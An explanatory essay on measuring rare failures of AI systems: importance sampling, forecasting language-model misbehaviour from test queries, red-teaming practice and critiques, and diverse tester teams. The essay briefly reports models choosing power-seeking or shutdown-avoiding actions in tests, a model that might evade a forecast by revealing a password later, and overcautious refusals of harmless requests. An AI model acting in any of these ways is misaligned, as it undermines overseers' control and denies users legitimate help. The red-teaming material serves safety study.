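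The average distance between interventions was 13.84 km with the new network and 7.73 km with a comparable one trained only on ordinary scenes. These averages come from 11 and 13 interventions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On recordings of dangerous scenes, the score for recognising pedestrians rose from 0.46 to 0.57, but training scenes that just contained more pedestrians raised it to 0.54. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra pedestrians rather than the corner cases.

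### Importance sampling

Testers can also estimate a failure rate from a simulator in which dangerous conditions are more common than in reality, provided they know how much more common. In this method, called *importance sampling*, they weight each run to correct for the difference.

Suppose that a lorry drops its load in front of a simulated car once in 100,000 runs, and that the car then crashes 10% of the time. The testers make the load fall in half of 1,000 runs. A run with a falling load gets a weight equal to its natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test, 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. If 50 of these 500 runs end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is

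50 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. By the rule of three, the testers would need about three million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash, and more than 50 million for an equally precise estimate.

The general formula is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ f(x) · p(x) / q(x)

where N is the number of runs, f(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of the run in normal use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

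The weights are accurate only if the estimate of how often the hazard occurs is accurate. If loads actually fall once in 10,000 runs, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and no number of extra simulations would reveal the mistake. The figure of one in a million also covers only crashes that involve falling loads. Each of the 500 runs without a falling load has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would add 0.002 to the estimate, 2,000 times the original figure. Even if none of them ends in a crash, the rule of three only limits the rate of such crashes to about 0.6%. Importance sampling is efficient for hazards already identified, but in this example it provides almost no information about other hazards.

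Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose which hazards to make more common. Their main example was a simulated self-driving car on a two-lane highway. In traffic modelled on real driving data, the car crashed about once in 6 million runs of 400 metres each. The researchers then trained the surrounding cars to behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments, which raised the crash rate to about one in 310. After weighting the results to correct for the extra dangerous manoeuvres, they got an estimate that agreed with the crash rate in normal traffic. A sufficiently precise estimate took 190 million runs in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic. The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it.

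Their estimates are unbiased for the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. If the driving data contain no cyclists at night, for example, neither the normal nor the altered simulation will include them, and the weights can't correct for that. Rahmani and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality as a key challenge in finding edge cases in driving.

### Forecasting from near misses

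Testers of a general-purpose language model can't easily list the hazards in advance, because users can type anything. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast failures from how close a model comes to failing in a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request a thousand times and then comply. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour. An elicitation probability of one in 10,000 is much more worrying than one in a billion, but the model would almost certainly pass a test that asked each query once.

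The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, so the slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line. For n live queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and convert it back into a probability.

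Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the scores lie exactly on a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. One query in 10,000 would then reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would reach about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A test that ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no failures.

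The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. The largest values from many distributions tend towards one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given value falls in a nearly straight line as the value rises. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with other regularities in language models that the scores should follow a Gumbel distribution, but they have not proved it.

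### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, on misuse, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, all meant to get dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for four Claude models, two finished versions and their two base models, from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. For worst-query risk, the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their method with a *log-normal baseline*, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many harmless queries largely determine its forecast for the few dangerous ones.

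The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Meaning | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the live queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
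| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The total risk across many queries can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but most of the forecasts were closer than that. Jones and colleagues report that forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time in their introduction and 72% in their results. The 86% covers only forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 live ones, while the 72% appears to cover all the combinations of test size, deployment size and model, including test sets of only 100 queries. Forecasts from small test sets were less accurate, with an average error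 of about 2.0 for 100 queries and 1.3 for 1,000.

If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

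Underestimates matter most for safety, because they can lead a developer to launch a dangerous model. The straight line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the baseline's in 72%. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that repeated the highest value in the test set. This was an easier test because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the elicitation probabilities were high enough to measure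 by sampling.

They also wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the worst set was to make a model choose a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When the model had not favoured the misaligned action anywhere in the test set, the errors rose to 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The model only answered multiple-choice questions, so its choices may differ from what it would do in a real task.

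### Queries missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, so their method only forecasts what happens when a model gets more queries of the kinds in the test. Suppose nobody in a trial of a chatbot writes in Swahili, but 5% of its later users do. The forecast would be the same whether the model handles Swahili well or badly. Extreme-value forecasting therefore helps with corner cases but doesn't protect against blind spots of this type. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial, but acknowledge that users may find new purposes for a model and attackers may adapt to it.

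A rare kind of query can make the forecast wrong even when the assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they made a forecast from 250 prompts, and the highest probability among another 2,050 was about 60 times larger (1.8 orders of magnitude).

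This was not an exact replication of the 2025 experiment on misuse, which would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. It is still a serious result, because the prompts came from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis points to several sources of error:

- **Chance.** The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. On the logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too high. This could help explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were underestimates.
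- **Curvature.** If the true scores lie on a curve, extending a straight line can give a forecast that is too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of input.** Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusually risky kind. A test set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, and a deployment of 2,050 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

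The queries in the original experiment probably varied less than real prompts, because a language model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions. That may be why the method did so much better in that experiment.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They tried this on a model instructed never to reveal a password. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the model became much less likely to reveal the password. With a gentler version of the training, the error on the WildChat prompts fell by a factor of 3.2.

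This training needs safeguards, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the usual safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The password appeared in 388 replies before the training and in none afterwards.

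### Why optimisation is not enough

A team that worries about missing a risky kind of prompt could use optimisation to search for it. Jones and colleagues warn against relying on this alone. An optimiser can find a failure so rare that it would never come up in practice, and a developer might then needlessly delay a launch or weaken a useful model. The optimiser can also miss a failure that matters because it gets stuck or searches in the wrong place. For example, a program that only rewords single requests won't find a failure that needs a long conversation.

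Forecasts also depend on assumptions, but different ones, so Jones and colleagues recommend weighing the two approaches against each other. Their warning about irrelevant failures applies less to a public chatbot that people want to attack, because an attacker can run the same optimiser and type in the inputs it finds.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. They make this point about importance sampling, but it applies to any search that finds such failures. A simulated crash harms nobody, but a software agent with access to real accounts could do damage while it is being tested.

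### Measuring very small probabilities

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when 10,000 answers were sampled per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

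Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they need to sample. They alter the model to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while ordinary sampling would usually find no failures.

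A developer who tests only one wording of a request can also miss a high risk of harmful answers to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.

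They then used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among queries not used for the forecast, and the predictions were accurate. But they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Almost every original request must therefore have had rewordings in both sets, which makes this a much easier test than predicting the worst case among new users' requests.

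Their smallest estimates are also hard to verify. The comparison with ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per request and excluded requests with no harmful answer among them. It therefore provides good evidence for probabilities around one in 1,000, but very little for an estimate of one in a billion. Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, an ordinary sample will contain about ten false alarms for every real failure.

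The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the second requirement by sampling only from the original model. They pause partway through the answers and put more of the remaining effort into the beginnings that look most likely to lead to a failure. Suppose one answer in 100 begins in a risky way, one in 100 of those becomes harmful, and no other answer does. Testers who start 1,000 answers will get about 10 risky beginnings. If they continue each of these 100 times, they will see about 10 harmful answers, each of which counts as 1/100 of an answer because its beginning was continued 100 times. The estimate is 10 × 0.01 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would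 need about 100,000 complete answers to produce 10 harmful ones. Liu and colleagues still need access to the model because they use signals from inside it to recognise risky beginnings.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that works without such access. It estimates the probability of a behaviour under an explicit distribution of prompts and describes the prompts that cause the most severe cases. Testers must specify the distribution, so the result applies to live use only if that distribution resembles what people type.

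Failures that only a few inputs trigger are even harder to measure. Testers can apply importance sampling to inputs as well as to answers, but if the sample contains no input that triggers the behaviour, the estimate is zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of individual rare events and suggests using these estimates as the elicitation probabilities in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Better measurements would reduce the noise in the scores, but the forecast would still be too low if the test set lacked the riskiest kind of query.

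## Red-teaming and what its reports show

A forecast leaves out any kind of query missing from the test set, so developers also need people who can think of new kinds. In *red-teaming*, people or programs are assigned to make a system fail so that developers can fix the failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and AI companies later borrowed the method from computer security.

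### An exercise from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises exercises with testers from outside the company. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to run a similar test on a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and can look up a customer's prescriptions.

1. Set the scope and the harms. The developers decide which version to test, who could come to harm, and who or what could cause it. Microsoft's red team, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain, starts from possible harms and works backwards to the ways they could come about. For the pharmacy, the harms might be a wrong dose for a child and the disclosure of another customer's prescriptions.

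2. Choose the testers. The harms determine what the testers need to know. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, misinformation and bias mattered more. The pharmacy might hire pharmacists, a security engineer and some of its customers.

3. Choose the access. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what customers will get. The interface matters too, because a tester with programming access can send thousands of questions, while an ordinary chat window encourages people to behave like customers.

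4. Probe. Open-ended instructions give testers the freedom to find risks that the developers haven't considered. With a fixed list of harms, which a team could draw up with guide words, the developers can make sure that somebody covers each one.

5. Record. Testers save the whole conversation and note the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. The developers also need the model version and settings to repeat the test.

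6. Judge severity. The developers compare each finding with their rules for the model. If no rule applies, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave. Judging can take specialist knowledge, since an engineer may see nothing wrong with a dose that would alarm a pharmacist.

7. Turn the finding into a repeatable test. One failing question becomes a set of similar questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3 by having GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers'. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or rewrote the ones that broke the rules. A vague unease, like that of some GPT-4o testers in 2025, is much harder to turn into a test.

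8. Fix and retest. A repair can create a new fault, so the developers also rerun tests that the system used to pass. If the pharmacy stopped the wrong doses by making the chatbot refuse every question about children, a parent could no longer ask whether a syrup contains sugar.

Microsoft repeated this cycle several times for its Phi-3 language models. Its red team only identifies the risks, and the teams that build each product are responsible for fixing them.

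### Hostile testers and ordinary users

Some testers imitate an attacker, and others imitate an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it goes to an ordinary user than to an attacker, but they note that most safety research assumes hostile intent.

| | Hostile tester | Tester playing an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Tries to get the chatbot to reveal somebody else's prescriptions | Asks in a hurry how much fever medicine to give a toddler |
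| Failure the tester is likely to reach | A corner case: a strange input that no honest customer would type | A blind spot: a common kind of question that the chatbot often gets wrong |
| Failure the tester is likely to miss | An everyday error that an attacker couldn't exploit | A failure that only a deliberate or very unusual input triggers |

Suppose 5% of the questions use a foreign brand name for a medicine, and the chatbot often gets these wrong. Testers who ask 1,000 questions in the same proportions as real customers will ask about 50 of this kind and should notice the problem. Testers who all grew up in one country might not ask any, which is one reason their backgrounds matter.

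Red-teaming mainly finds corner cases that somebody would cause on purpose. Testers who ask realistic questions will seldom come across a rare accident, and hostile testers have no reason to look for one unless an attacker could use it. Simulation and what-if questioning are better suited to finding accidental combinations, such as a rare drug name and an alarm in the same speech recording.

Microsoft has tested for both kinds of user. In one exercise, its testers held long conversations with a chatbot while pretending to be in distress, for example after losing a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a boss and a secretary, without specifying gender. They sent each request 50 times and recorded the genders in the pictures. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce 35 or more male bosses in 50 pictures only about once in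 300 tests, so 50 pictures are enough to reveal a strong bias.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the most fully documented early exercise, which took place at Anthropic. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The assistant gave two answers at each turn, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After about four turns, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic used the choices between answers to train a second model to score how harmful an answer was, then used the scores to make its assistants safer.

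The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful. Anthropic had earlier found that giving a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made it less toxic on a fixed set of prompts, but the crowdworkers found these models about as easy to provoke as models without the examples. Models trained on human preferences were harder to provoke, and this advantage grew with model size. Assistants that wrote 16 answers and showed only the two least harmful were the hardest to provoke, but often because they were evasive.

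Anthropic's red-teaming was narrower than the number of attempts suggests. About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts. Anthropic paid by the task, and some workers saved time by reusing one sentence with different words filled in. No worker asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the dataset.

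People also disagreed on what counted as a success. Three reviewers and the original worker rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The problems with coverage and judgement are more likely to persist because they come from how people work.

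### Company teams and a public event

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major models since DALL-E 2 in 2022 and describes some of the results in *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models. In tests of GPT-4o's speech functions, the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. The testers, who had a wide range of voices and accents, were looking for new risks, but OpenAI also used their recordings to check how well the model performed for different speakers. Uneven performance across speakers is one of the most likely blind spots in a speech service.

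Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In one case study, an application that processed videos with AI used outdated ordinary video software that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Testers who examined only the AI model would have missed this fault. The developers updated the software and isolated it from the network.

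Another Microsoft exercise tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Their safety training was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training text.

The best-known public exercise took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, including this one and Anthropic's crowdworker study. Testers from crowdworking sites and live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those at live events could do only one. Two of the company exercises lasted six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues found that people with little time tended to choose harms that were easy to produce, which may leave more difficult ones untested. A public event can bring in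 many kinds of people, but they need enough time to find more than the obvious faults.

### Why attack counts are not failure rates

Researchers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of these rates often do not support claims about which system is safer. The rate depends on which attacks the testers choose, how many tries they get and who judges the answers.

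Suppose red-team testers make 500 attempts to get private data from the pharmacy chatbot and 100 succeed, an attack success rate of 20%. If 100 of the chatbot's million monthly conversations are equally skilled attacks, about 20 will succeed, or 0.002% of all conversations. If the chatbot also gives a dangerous dose in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, that adds about 1,000 failures a month, which the 20% doesn't include. The developers can't calculate either monthly figure from the test alone.

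The number of tries can change the result just as much. If a question has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, testers who may ask it up to 50 times will get one 64% of the time. In Anthropic's study, four turns with two answers each gave a worker eight chances. If the answers had been independent, a success rate of 35% per conversation would have required only about 5% of answers to be harmful. They weren't independent, because workers built on earlier replies, but the calculation shows how much the rates per answer and per conversation can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues compare careless use of success rates to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

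Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the attack success rate depends on the evaluator. They gave the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B to eight automated evaluators, which produced success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and got 5.0%. The classifier with the lowest rate missed many successful requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The tool with the highest rate flagged many refusals as successful attacks, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

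The same scores can give different success rates, depending on the threshold. One evaluator scored answers from two models on a scale of 1 to 5. Across both models, the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The choice of evaluator mattered less when differences were large. With a second method of attack, the success rate against Llama-3-8B rose by 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the evaluator, so the same method ranked as more effective under all eight. A comparison can therefore be useful if the testers keep the requests, the number of tries and the judge the same. It still measures resistance to those attacks, not how often customers will get a harmful answer.

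### What automation adds

Microsoft's red team could no longer test its growing number of products entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that can write variations on a question, send them to a model and score the replies. The tool can also repeat the same question many times to estimate the probability that it produces a failure (its elicitation probability), which a tester can't estimate from seeing the failure once.

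Many researchers have automated some of their red-teaming. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 42 combined manual methods with AI, for instance by having one model write test questions for another. Only 20 relied on people alone, and the rest used a search algorithm or attacked a specific part of the system.

However, making more attempts doesn't necessarily mean testing more ideas. A program that writes 500 variations on each of 20 questions makes 10,000 attempts but tests only about 20 ideas. If one idea works every time, the report will list 500 successes for what may be a single fault. The program will also tend to repeat whatever its judge rewards. Feffer and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on an existing collection of offensive conversations recognise only certain types of offence, so a search guided by one would miss the others.

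Few red-teaming studies check whether their attacks repeat one another. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were. Anthropic found that crowdworkers also repeat themselves, so variety is worth measuring in manual exercises too. A team can group its findings by cause and count the groups instead of the attempts. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automation to free human testers for the areas where they add most. Those areas are probably new kinds of harm, since a program can easily produce many variants of a known failure.

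### "Security theater"

Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming finds real problems. All six exercises they studied uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object that companies and regulators treat a loosely defined activity as an answer to every risk, which they say verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

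The six exercises had little in common. In some, testers looked for specific dangers, such as threats to national security, while in others they looked for anything "harmful". Only three of the public reports included examples of what the testers found, and none included the full cost. The companies often didn't say how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked.

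None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed the worst faults, so this doesn't prove that the exercises were for show. But Feffer and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest: a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend stopping a launch, and outside testers usually have no power to stop one. The sample is small and covers only exercises with public reports, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private.

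Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found a bias toward harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine of the papers studied only disputed harms, and 19 studied only harms that people agree on, such as leaks of private information. Repairs for disputed harms can make a model overcautious. The review cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which models refused harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. Repairs prompted by red-teaming can therefore create a blind spot in how a model handles ordinary users' requests.

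Feffer and colleagues wrote a list of questions for teams to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. They also want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met its goals, what the developers did about the findings, and what other tests they ran.

### Questioning the plan

Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have reduced red-teaming to attacking finished models. In their account, it began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and its central question is what a team did or didn't do that could cause a failure in real conditions. They would apply it at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

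At inception, the pharmacy's red team would ask whether customers need a chatbot at all, and what it must never do. At the data stage, it would ask whose questions are missing from the training examples. Somebody might then notice the lack of foreign brand names before the developers trained the model, when the names would be easy to add. During maintenance, the team would check whether anyone would notice if the answers slowly got worse. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the stored conversations.

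Red-teaming a system from the first idea to retirement, as Majumdar and colleagues propose, could uncover the causes of blind spots, which attacks on a finished model often don't reveal. But they report no trial comparing this approach with ordinary red-teaming. They also admit that it would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from computer security may not suit systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. The criticism by Feffer and colleagues also bears on the proposal, because such a broad practice would be even harder to define and report consistently unless each stage had its own goals and records. Much of the early work would also resemble a premortem, which Majumdar and colleagues themselves recommend before development begins.

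### The practitioners' reply

Companies that do red-teaming concede part of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues, citing Feffer and colleagues, write that red-teaming alone is "not a panacea". They add that findings go out of date when a model changes, exercises are expensive, and testers need more expertise as models improve. They also want outsiders to set thresholds for acceptable risk and procedures for holding developers accountable for the risks they discover. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on red-teaming, even experienced companies wanted clearer guidance.

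Bullwinkel and colleagues defend open-ended red-teaming. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures harms that are already defined and makes models easy to compare. Red-teaming can discover a harm that no benchmark covers, and developers can then build a benchmark for it. In their view, no system is ever completely secure, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, not to prove the system safe. That standard suits deliberate attacks, but it doesn't help with blind spots, which ordinary users run into without trying.

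Microsoft's red team partly addresses Majumdar and colleagues' concern about a narrow focus on models, since it tests whole applications and imitates ordinary users. It doesn't meet their demand for scrutiny from inception, because the published cases concern systems that already existed. The biggest gap is in reporting. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the number of operations and products but not how many failures the team found, how many the developers fixed, or whether any finding delayed a launch.

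## Diverse teams: field experiments, surveys and interviews

Companies that hire outside red-team testers often look for people with varied backgrounds. They reason that people with different knowledge and experience miss different failures, so a mixed team finds more failures than an equally large team of similar people. For this to work, the testers have to differ in what they notice, and the team has to act on a failure that only one tester notices.

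Members of a team can differ in age, gender or ethnicity (*demographic* diversity) and in training or profession (*disciplinary* diversity). Testers can also differ in their *experience as users*, such as which languages they speak to a chatbot or which medicines they take.

### How much five testers find

Researchers who study how easy software is to use have a formula for the number of testers a team needs. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies in which users tried out an interface or evaluators inspected one. If one person has a probability p of finding an average problem, n people should find

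share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them miss it. The average p was 0.31, so five people would find 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of the problems.

But p varied from 0.12 for users of an office software package to 0.58 for one group of specialists who inspected a banking system. With five people, the formula gives 47% for the office package and 99% for the banking system. Fifteen people tested the office package and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. More testers would probably have found more problems.

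The formula also uses one average for all problems. Suppose half the problems are obvious (p = 0.6) and half are subtle (p = 0.02). The average is still 0.31, but five testers would find 99% of the obvious problems and only 10% of the subtle ones, or 54% overall. Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are harder to find than others, but they considered the simple version accurate enough for practical purposes.

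The formula is most misleading when an entire group of testers can't notice a fault. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gets foreign brand names wrong. Five testers who have only bought medicine in one country might never type such a name, and would then have no chance of finding the fault. Two testers who grew up abroad, each with a 30% chance of noticing it, would find it with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

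Mixing the testers leaves a team of fixed size with fewer people of each kind. Suppose the chatbot has a second fault that only the local testers can notice, and each of them also has a 30% chance of noticing it. Five testers of the same kind would find an average of 0.83 faults, and a team of three and two would find 1.17. If everyone could notice both faults equally well, either team would find 1.66. A mixed team therefore does better only when some people are much worse than others at noticing a particular fault.

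Nielsen (2000) recommends testing three or four users from each group if there are two distinct groups, and three from each if there are more. If only members of one group could notice a fault, and each had a 30% chance of noticing it, three of them would still all miss it 34% of the time.

These numbers apply to common problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* notes that five users find 85% of only those problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tested tasks. By the rule of three, a team would need about 300 users for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one user in 100. No panel of that size, however diverse, can be expected to find a corner case that arises once in 100,000 conversations unless someone on it knows what to try.

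### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams is in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argue that the best individual problem solvers tend to think alike, so a team picked at random can do better than a team of the best. According to the University of Michigan's press release about the paper, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, "diversity" here meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

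A solver in the theorem is a rule that takes one answer and returns another. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with three solvers and four possible answers, of which D is the best:

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
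| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 has the best average result, 0.75 compared with 0.69 for each of the others. If it starts from A, it gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solver 2 can move the group from B to C, and Solver 1 can then move it to D.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Everyone values the answers in the same way, no two answers are equally good, and one is the best.
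- A solver never makes an answer worse, and using the same solver twice in a row adds nothing.
- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- One solver has a higher average result than all the others.
- The members of a group take turns until none of them can improve the answer.
- There are unlimited identical copies of each solver.

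Then, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly picked solvers does better than a group of the best N₁ solvers from a random pool of N.

Thompson's (2014) *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and Solver 1 is the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce at least one copy of every solver, and the conditions guarantee that such a group finds the best answer. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly produce more than fifty copies of Solver 1, so the "best fifty" are all copies of Solver 1 and sometimes get stuck.

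Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial, because it compares a group that includes everyone with copies of one member. She also found that the original version left out the condition that no two answers are equally good, without which the theorem is false. She argues that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't choose from thousands of clones of each applicant.

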